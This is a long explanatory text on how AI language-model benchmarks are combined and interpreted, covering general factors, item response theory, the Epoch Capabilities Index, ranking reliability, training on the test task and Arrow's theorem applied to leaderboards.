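In a larger group of 409 configurations, Zhu found a weaker cluster and a stronger one. The weaker cluster had 302 mostly older configurations, which averaged 13.7 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and the stronger had 107 mostly newer ones, which averaged 37.1. If two tests had these averages and a standard deviation of 10 within each cluster, their scores would have a correlation of 0.51 across all 409 configurations, even with no correlation within either cluster.

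**The structural test** was whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own once the trend over time is removed. Zhu used a common rule that keeps a component as a factor only if it is larger than random numbers would produce. A component's size can be measured in benchmarks' worth of variation, out of a total of 12. Before the adjustment for date, the first component was worth 9.53 benchmarks, far above its threshold of 1.79, and the second was worth 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57. After the adjustment, the rule again kept only one factor, so the economic benchmarks failed the test.

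Zhu also set the number of factors to three. All four economic benchmarks then loaded most heavily on the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of factual questions with a penalty for wrong answers, loaded more heavily on it than two of the economic benchmarks did, so the factor doesn't simply represent the ability to do paid work.

In **the predictive test**, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. One set of predictions used only a model's average on those eleven, and the other used its scores on three factors. Zhu fitted the formulas on some of the models and tested them on the rest. The average accounted for 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors accounted for 80.8%. The gain was small but statistically significant overall and for three of the four economic benchmarks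 individually.

A single number was therefore sufficient by the structural test but not by the predictive one. Zhu attributes this to the tests' different thresholds. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to show up in the structural test, but a much smaller one can improve predictions. The extra information is not specific to economic tasks, because using three factors improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks by slightly more on average.

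The predictive result depends on the statistical method. The three factors did better than the plain average on all four economic benchmarks with two kinds of linear regression, but the average did better with two methods based on decision trees. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they made smaller errors. The plain average was also a rather weak comparison. Even if there were only one ability, the average would not be the best estimate of it, because it gives an erratic benchmark as much weight as a dependable one. A carefully weighted single score might have reduced the three factors' advantage. Zhu did try the leading factor on its own, but it accounted for only 11% of the variation, so it was clearly not a good substitute for such a score.

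The size of the errors matters more to a buyer than the choice between one number and three. Across the four economic benchmarks, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations with the average and 0.43 with the three factors. With errors of that size, two models predicted to score the same on a benchmark will typically differ by about 0.47 × √2 ≈ 0.67 standard deviations if the prediction uses the average, and 0.61 if it uses the three factors. Predictions for GDPval were better, with the factors accounting for 88% of the variation. But Grok 4.3 without reasoning still scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than its factors predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored markedly lower than predicted. A single number separates weak models from strong ones well, but a buyer choosing between two strong models still has reason to look at the benchmark closest to the work they need done.

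### Does progress explain the general factor away?

Among children aged 6 to 16, those with bigger feet tend to know more words because both foot size and vocabulary grow with age, so the correlation isn't evidence of a general factor behind the two. Johnson and colleagues removed the effects of age before comparing their three test sets. Similarly, if a correlation between benchmarks disappeared after controlling for release date, it would provide little evidence about how models' abilities are related.

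In all of these studies, the correlations became weaker but did not disappear, and the general factor remained the largest. Release date also differs somewhat from age because it stands for better training data, better algorithms and more computing power. Zhu points out that the trend therefore includes real progress. This shared improvement shows whether the models of 2026 are more capable than those of 2024, but it doesn't help someone choose between two models released in the same month.

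Size is a stronger candidate for a cause, because developers can change it deliberately. Psychologists have never had a comparable variable that they could change in people. Ilić and Gignac describe an experiment with versions of Google's PaLM 2 that had between about 4 and 16 billion parameters. Performance on 27 benchmarks generally rose with size, though more smoothly on some than on others. If making a model larger improves many abilities at once, size is one reason they correlate. In that case, showing that the general factor is partly a proxy for size helps explain the factor without making it an illusion.

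But high scores can have a common cause that isn't a common ability. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does on apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only improve that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities need separate work, and developers fund all of it because customers want all the abilities. Similarly, a child whose rich family hired a tutor for every subject would tend to get good grades in all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly alike in both worlds, and Thomson made essentially the same point about mental tests.

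In the contingent world, where abilities rise together only because developers work on all of them, an ability should fall behind when developers neglect it or can no longer pay to improve it. Epoch AI counts Claude's weakness at advanced mathematics as slight evidence for this, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as possibly better evidence. Neither is conclusive, since training on one kind of task might still improve others. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that their developers have not prepared them for, to see whether the scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual.

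## How is a single capability score built, and what does it assume?

Few benchmarks are useful for comparing a language model from 2023 with one from 2026, because the older model would get nearly everything wrong on the newest benchmarks and the newer model would get nearly everything right on the oldest. Averaging each model's available scores would not help, because 60% on a hard benchmark may be a better result than 90% on an easy one.

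Examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. One solution is item response theory (IRT), a family of formulas that give the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Ability is a latent trait, meaning that examiners can't observe it directly and have to infer it from the pattern of answers.

### Item response theory

The simplest version, called the one-parameter or Rasch model, puts people and items on the same scale. If a person has ability θ and an item has difficulty b, the chance of a right answer is

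P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when two units higher and 27% when one unit lower. A plot of this chance against ability is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

The odds of a right answer, P/(1 − P), are e^(θ − b), so each extra unit of ability multiplies them by e, or about 2.72. If Anna's ability is one unit above Ben's, her odds are about 2.72 times his on every question. The examiner can therefore compare them even if they answered different questions, as long as the formula is right and the difficulties are known.

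Some items separate strong candidates from weak ones more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each item a slope, a:

P = 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. Someone with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of answering the steep item correctly and a 62% chance on the shallow one. For someone with an ability of −1, the chances are 12% and 38%. The steep item is easier for the first person and harder for the second, so the order of difficulty is no longer the same for everyone. A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success to allow for guessing.

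### From items to benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work. They used each model's percentage score on a benchmark, because answers to individual questions are often unavailable. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α is

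score = 1/(1 + e^−α(C − D)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most to passing most, so the slope is steep.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They did not use release dates, model sizes or computing power in the calculation.

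### Linking benchmarks

Models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models connect them. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Score on benchmark X | Score on benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Linking model | 88% | 27% |
| New model | not tested | 88% |

Suppose X has difficulty 0 and both slopes are 1. Then the old model's capability is 0 and the linking model's is 2. The linking model's 27% on Y puts it one unit below Y's difficulty, so Y's difficulty is 3. The new model is two units above that, at 5. It should score 99.3% on X, which it has never taken.

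Checking the slope of Y requires at least two linking models. Suppose a second one scores 95% on X, which gives it a capability of 3, and 73% on Y. If Y had a slope of 1, its one-unit advantage over the first linking model would raise the score on Y only from 27% to 50%. The rise to 73% implies that Y has a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 2.5. The new model's capability is then 3.5 instead of 5. It is still the most capable of the four, but its lead over the old model is 30% smaller.

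A comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may depend on several such links. A faulty linking benchmark can distort the distance between all the models on either side of it.

### Saturation

Suppose that a model's capability rises from 2 to 3, and both benchmarks in the table below have a slope of 1.

| Benchmark difficulty | Score at capability 2 | Score at capability 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
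| 1 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| −2 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

The same improvement raises the score by 15 points on one benchmark and about 1 point on the other. On a 100-question test, a score of 98.2% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the smaller gain could easily go unnoticed. The easier benchmark is saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish better models from worse ones. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

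The same gain in percentage points can therefore require different gains in capability, even on a single benchmark. With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 65% takes about 0.6 units of capability, while going from 73% to 88% takes one unit.

Scores near zero are just as uninformative. On the newest benchmarks, most models are still on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. The top of the curve can also be too high. If 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and the formula will underestimate its capability.

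### The zero and the unit

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

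Epoch AI uses the same method to calculate its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. To get convenient numbers, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 in the original study, so one unit on the study's scale equals about 24 index points. The rescaling is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80.

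A model's score can also change when its own results have not, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new data come in. The original study's estimate for the first version of GPT-4 converts to 125 index points. By September 2026, the model's score on the index was 126.2.

### Are the distances real?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This would make the index an interval scale, but a good fit to the data does not establish that it is one.

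To see why, replace each capability C with K = e^C and each difficulty D with L = e^D. The formula becomes

score = K^α/(K^α + L^α),

which predicts exactly the same scores. But models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale are now at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The two gaps between them used to be equal, and now the second is 2.7 times the first. Both scales put the models in the same order, and no benchmark result could show which has the right spacing.

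The logistic curve is a choice, and Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. With the line, equal gains in points on a benchmark represent equal gains in capability until the score reaches a limit. The line accounted for 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve for 86.4%, so the data give little reason to prefer either.

Treating differences between scores as amounts of capability would be more reasonable if a difference of a given size had the same consequences everywhere on the scale. On the benchmarks, one extra unit of capability should offset one extra unit of difficulty for weak and strong models. A step on the scale should also correspond to a regular change in something outside the benchmarks that already has units, much as the mercury column's readings rose with the pressure of a gas.

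The best candidate so far is the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures. When they tested the line on the remaining models, the R² was 0.85. According to the fit, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability, which is between 4 and 5 index points.

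If that relationship holds across the whole scale, a 5-point lead means that the better model can handle tasks about twice as long. The index counts going from one-minute to two-minute tasks as the same amount of progress as going from one-day to two-day tasks. This is a choice, and someone who measured progress in hours of work would count the second step as larger.

### Do benchmarks work the same way for every model?

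The method gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models. This assumes what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to its construct in the same way in all the groups being compared. The assumption fails if two models have the same capability but one has an advantage on a particular benchmark.

A single score will inevitably mispredict some results because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really a single number, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81. The errors fit the "Claudiness" pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves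 images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index score despite being very capable in its own field.

Contamination could also break invariance, because it raises some models' scores but not others'. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked for signs of this in a similar scale, built from 4,605 scores of 782 models. Of the ten benchmarks that linked older models to newer ones, nine had enough data to test. On six of those nine, models with the same estimated capability tended to score differently depending on their release year. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would other changes in how developers train models.

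Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models changed enough to affect Zhu's estimate of how fast the price of a given level of capability fell between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimated fall was 59% a year with all ten linking benchmarks and 32% without the six. These figures treat the capability estimates as exact. The method Zhu had chosen in advance, which allows for errors in the capability estimates, gave 40% with all ten and 29% without the six, a difference that could be due to chance.

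Ho and colleagues had checked for a related problem, that developers might train specifically for well-known benchmarks. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers publish results on and from benchmarks that those developers ignore. The first set gave estimates only 0.12 units higher, which is less than three months of progress at the rate they measured, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is reassuring about the order and rough size of the estimates, but the comparison used only 19 benchmarks, all from 2024 or later, so the problem could still affect the older benchmarks that connect the early models to the rest.

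### The same items in other languages

Translation gives a stricter test of invariance, since the items are supposed to be the same in every language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 language models on 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on a version of MMLU in seven. They fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter item response models separately in each language and compared the results.

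The order of difficulty of the mathematics problems was moderately consistent across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 under the one-parameter model. The correlation ranged from 0.72 for German and Russian to 0.19 for French and Telugu. The slopes were much less consistent, with an average correlation of about 0.10, so an item that separated strong models from weak ones in Spanish might not do so in Japanese. Random error does not explain this result, because slopes were much more consistent when Dhar and colleagues estimated them separately from two halves of the models within one language. They traced much of the inconsistency in difficulty to items that had become unusually easy or hard in translation.

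The extra parameters had little effect on how well the formulas ranked items by difficulty, but they made the shortened tests worse. Dhar and colleagues shortened each test by keeping the half of its items that a given formula rated most informative. On MMLU, the half chosen by the one-parameter formula ranked the language models almost exactly as the full test did, with a typical rank correlation of 1.00. The correlation was 0.76 for the half chosen using difficulty, slope and guessing.

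A whole benchmark should be steadier than a single item, because the quirks of hundreds of questions partly cancel out. The study therefore doesn't show that the slopes in Epoch AI's index are wrong. But the slopes determine the distances on the scale, as in the example with X and Y, and slopes were the part of item response theory least well preserved in translation.

### When two indexes agree

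*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) presents an alternative scale. It also fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, though not a logistic one, and gives less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions closely resemble those of others. Ho and colleagues had pointed out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in their method. When Lin and Lin added four copies of a benchmark to a collection covering 354 model configurations, the configurations moved an average of 1.9 places in the ranking under equal weighting and 0.6 places under Lin and Lin's weighting.

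They then applied their method to 14 benchmarks run by Artificial Analysis and compared the resulting ranking with the one from its Intelligence Index. Across 603 configurations, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.970. Kendall's τ was 0.862, which means that the rankings agreed on about 93% of the 181,503 pairs of configurations and disagreed on more than 12,000. Both put Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting first, but Kimi K3 was 9th in one and 17th in the other, and a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash was 19th and 32nd.

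This agreement shows that the overall order doesn't depend much on the formula used to combine the scores. It is only weak evidence that the order is correct, because the two rankings use many of the same test results. If a model had memorised one of the shared benchmarks, it would rank higher in both. The configurations also range from very weak to very strong, so any sensible method would rank most pairs in the same order.

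Predicting results that the method has not used is a better test. In a separate collection of 148 benchmarks, Lin and Lin hid groups of related benchmarks, ranked the models on the others and compared this ranking with the hidden scores. The average rank correlation was about 0.80. Their special weighting made no clear difference to the predictions, but using all the available benchmarks gave better predictions than using a selection of ten. On BIG-bench, an older collection of tasks, the average correlation was only 0.25. That test covered 30 configurations from three families of models, and the predictions were for single tasks, which are harder to predict than whole benchmarks.

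A single scale can also fail within a benchmark. Zhu had the answers to individual questions for five benchmarks and fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. The resulting rankings had a median correlation of 0.73 with the overall capability scale, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10.

### What the index is good for

The index allows comparisons that no single benchmark can. It also predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks. Of the 38 benchmarks in the original study, 18 had enough data for the same test, and their median R² was 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the index. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had been tested on it. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly left out a random selection of benchmarks, the estimated rate of progress stayed close to its original value, with 95% of the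 results between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

In data that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026, these were the leading models:

| Model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

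The intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the index which of the four models is best, but we can say with some confidence that all four are ahead of GPT-5, the top model a year earlier with a score of 150.

Some uses of the index need only the order of the models. For example, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scored 157.3. The first model to score higher was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind the leaders. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale would not change that lag, although the margins of error in the two scores could.

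Claims about the speed of progress also depend on the distances between scores. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years as in the two before.

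GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. If each point above 137 counted about half as much as a point below it, the ranking of models would stay the same, but progress would have been steady. The method for detecting a change of speed is also unreliable. When Ho and colleagues tried it on simulated data with steady progress, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

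METR's time horizon supports the claim that progress accelerated, because its growth rate also rose in 2024, by 40%. That measure comes from timing people on tasks, so it doesn't depend on the spacing of Epoch AI's scale. Both measures show that progress sped up, but by different amounts. Because the distances on Epoch AI's scale are uncertain, it can be trusted to show little more than that an acceleration happened.

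## Why do benchmarks rank the same models differently?

Two benchmarks can test much the same thing and still rank the same models differently. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on NQ-Open, which consists of short factual questions, and ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions. The two benchmarks ordered the models differently in about 28.5% of the 1,830 possible pairs.

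Some of the disagreement between two benchmarks could be luck. A model's training may also have prepared it better for one test than for the other, or the model may really be better at one kind of question. A longer test reduces the effect of luck, and giving every model equal practice would remove differences in preparation. But if models are good at different things, someone has to decide how much each ability counts before there can be a single ranking.

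Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders)/(all pairs).

Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge agreed on 71.5% of pairs and disagreed on 28.5%, so their tau was 0.715 − 0.285 = 0.43.

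### Chance

Suppose one model can answer 72% of the questions in a domain and another can answer 69%, and each gets its own 1,000 random questions. The weaker model will score higher about one time in 14. Two such tests will rank the models in opposite orders about 13% of the time, even though both measure the same ability. With 4,000 questions for each model, the tests will disagree only about 0.3% of the time.

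NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge still ranked the models substantially differently when Zhang and colleagues counted only statistically significant changes, so chance is not the main reason the two benchmarks disagree.

Adding questions can also fail to settle an order. This is a particular problem with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent needs a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions, and some models work better with one scaffold than with another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, each with only two or three scaffolds. They estimated how well a ranking of the models would hold up with other tasks and other scaffolds. For n tasks and k scaffolds, their measure of reliability is

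M/(M + T/n + S/k + R/(nk)).

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T comes from models being better at particular tasks, S comes from models suiting particular scaffolds, and R is the remaining variation. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by n but does not change S/k. If M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability can never exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) ≈ 0.67. With six scaffolds, the limit is 0.86.

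Reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 on the nine benchmarks, and adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it by at most 0.097 on any of them. Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, had the lowest reliability. It already has 300 tasks, and adding more could raise its reliability only to 0.153. These estimates are rough because there were so few scaffolds.

Rankings are much more reliable for a buyer who wants to compare complete systems, each consisting of a model and its scaffold. Their reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, because the scaffold's effect is then part of what the buyer wants to measure.

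Using more benchmarks improves a ranking of models across many kinds of task more than using longer ones. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model that does unusually well on one benchmark gains less from it when eight others also count. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of about 0.71. Even with all the data, many models ranked next to each other had close to an even chance of being in the wrong order.

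### Training on the test task

A pupil who spends weeks practising exam-style questions will probably beat an equally able classmate who has never seen that kind of question. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) calls the equivalent in language models "training on the test task". Developers may, for example, include questions and answers in the training text, or choose the mixture of text that leads to the best benchmark scores. Contamination is more like cheating by seeing the exam paper in advance, because the test's own questions are in the training data. Training on the test task doesn't require that, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider it malpractice.

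They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step mathematics problems. The researchers then gave all the models the same further training (fine-tuning), using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards there was no significant difference between the older and newer models.

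Fine-tuning only some of the older models gave them a similar lead over the rest, which supports the idea that practice explains the gap. Another experiment suggests that the newer models had not simply memorised answers, which should have helped them in any question format. The newer models had no apparent advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the usual format, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer. They pulled ahead when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

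### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang and colleagues applied this approach to whole rankings. They used 61 models from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, and each had at least 1,000 training examples that were separate from the test questions. The researchers fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training examples, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one on that benchmark's test questions. They call a model's performance after fine-tuning its potential.

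| | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between benchmarks (τ) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Average agreement of NQ-Open with the others (τ) | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks (τ) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Share of variation in the first component, all models | 70% | 86% |
| Share of variation in the first component, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

On average, two benchmarks ranked 76% of the pairs of models in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open and ARC-Challenge disagreed on 28.5% of the pairs of models before fine-tuning and on about 10.5% afterwards.

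Zhang and colleagues describe the table of scores after fine-tuning as "essentially rank one". One number for each model, together with each benchmark's average score and sensitivity to that number, can reproduce most of the table. The number rises with the computation used to train the model.

The agreement could be a side effect of the fine-tuning. To check this, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text written in 2025, after all the models had been released. For models without instruction training, their ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed well with their benchmark rankings after it (average τ of 0.78). Fine-tuning therefore seems to have revealed differences that already existed. The agreement was only 0.51 for models trained to follow instructions, but that training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

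### Preparation without training data

Many benchmarks have no training examples, and training on examples from elsewhere can distort the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 examples from various sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the source.

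Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which they use to teach the model the format. The model then answers each of the benchmark's own questions many times, and a training algorithm rewards the most common answer to each question. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts over many different wrong answers. The right answer is then the most common, so training can make the model give it nearly every time without anyone telling the model it is right. If a wrong answer is the most common, training reinforces the mistake. The method should therefore mainly bring out what a model can already do.

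This procedure brought the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together. Wang and Heckel also trained models on only half the questions of another benchmark. The models did almost as well on the other half, so the models had not merely adapted to particular questions.

Wang and Heckel also tested Qwen2.5-Math, a model with 7 billion parameters, against versions of it that had received extra training in reasoning. In previously published scores, these versions led by an average of 27 percentage points. Once all the models had received the same preparation for the test, the gap almost vanished. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model, kept its lead, so unequal preparation can't explain every difference between the models.

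### Is there a single ranking of potential?

The case for a single underlying ranking is strong for the models and tasks that Zhang and colleagues studied, but they studied a limited set. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and such a wide range raises agreement by itself, so agreement would probably be lower among models of similar size. The range doesn't explain why agreement rose after fine-tuning, since the models were the same before and after. The study also included no leading commercial models, which many buyers want to compare.

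The tasks were also fairly similar. Of the 24 benchmarks, 22 compared the probabilities a model gave to fixed answers, and none involved agents. Zhang and colleagues left out five others because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve on them after fine-tuning. Leaving these out may have raised the final agreement. They also dropped a benchmark whose original ranking conflicted with nearly all the others, but including it would have lowered the starting figure of 0.52.

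Some real differences in ability may remain even after equal preparation. The two mathematics benchmarks agreed at 0.84 and the two science benchmarks at 0.77, but the average agreement between a mathematics benchmark and a science one was 0.66. Chance alone should have affected all these figures about equally. But this is weak evidence, because each group had only two benchmarks, and benchmarks from some other groups agreed as closely across groups as within them.

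Whether a model's potential matters depends on what the user plans to do with it. Zhang's blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* recommends ordinary leaderboards to people who want a model that works immediately, and the new rankings to those who will train it on their own data. An employer who needs a Portuguese interpreter tomorrow should hire someone who speaks Portuguese, even if another candidate would speak it better after a year of lessons. Practice on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. Someone who uses the model as released benefits from that training, so an adjustment that removes its effect can hide a difference the user cares about.

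Zhang and colleagues accept that both kinds of ranking are useful. But they doubt users can simply rely on the benchmark closest to their work, because no benchmark matches it exactly and even benchmarks of the same skill rank models differently when the models are tested as released. They also point out that companies often adapt models before using them. However, some commercial developers make fine-tuning difficult, so outsiders can't measure those models' potential by fine-tuning them or make much use of that potential.

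### Averages and their weights

If models' strengths really differ, a single ranking depends on how much each test counts, as with the quizzes on sport and history. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in translation, while another scores 70 and 65. The first model ranks higher if the two tests count equally, but the second ranks higher if translation counts twice as much as mathematics.

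| Weight of mathematics | Weight of translation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 67.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 66 | 67 |

The first model is ahead whenever mathematics gets more than 3/7 of the weight, or about 43%, but we can't determine from the scores whether mathematics should get that much.

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, either. A test with widely spread scores counts for more in an average than one with close scores, whether or not it is more important. Suppose someone replaces half the reference answers on the mathematics test with random ones. If each question has four options, the models should match a quarter of the random answers, so their expected scores fall to 57.5 and 47.5. The first model is still better at mathematics and the second at translation, but the second now leads the equally weighted average by 56.25 to 53.75. Zhang and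 Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, changed the order of models on a real leaderboard by adding random answers in this way.

### Majorities that go in a circle

One way to avoid comparing points on different tests is to use only the order of the models on each. The simplest such rule puts one model above another if it wins on more of the benchmarks. As with the three pictures of a city, the result can be a circle:

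| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Programming | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Translation | 60 | 45 | 75 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65 | 66.7 |

A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The averages rank C first, B second and A third, even though most of the benchmarks put A above B and B above C.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found circles like this in real data. It compared models on accuracy, speed and answer length on MMLU's formal logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. When the researchers searched other combinations of three accuracy and efficiency measures, they found circles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

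### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Arrow's theorem, introduced earlier for respects of similarity, applies to benchmarks too. With at least three models and two benchmarks, no rule that uses only the order of the models on each benchmark can meet all four of its conditions:

- The rule always produces a consistent overall ranking.
- If one model is above another on every benchmark, it is also above it overall.
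- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each benchmark.
- No single benchmark always determines the overall order by itself.

Majority comparison breaks the first condition. A ranking based on mathematics alone would break the last. Many leaderboards use a model's win rate, the share of all its comparisons with other models that it wins, and this breaks the third. Zhang and Hardt illustrate the problem with three models and nine tasks, then add a fourth model, D:

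| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order with D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first A and B tie, with ten wins each. Then D is added. B beats D on all nine tasks and A beats D on only six, so B leads by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt's figures give A 17, but the correct total is 16.) Adding D doesn't change the order of A and B on any task.

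*Beyond Arrow* reports a similar case on MMLU's world history questions, using average rank instead of win rate. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5.

The win rate is harder to manipulate, though. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the win rate, 13 under the average score and 12 under majority comparison. The majority-comparison figure assumes that training on a task always puts the model first on that task.

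The theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because they depend on the size of the gaps between models as well as the models' order. Averages can meet all four conditions, but only by treating points on different tests as comparable.

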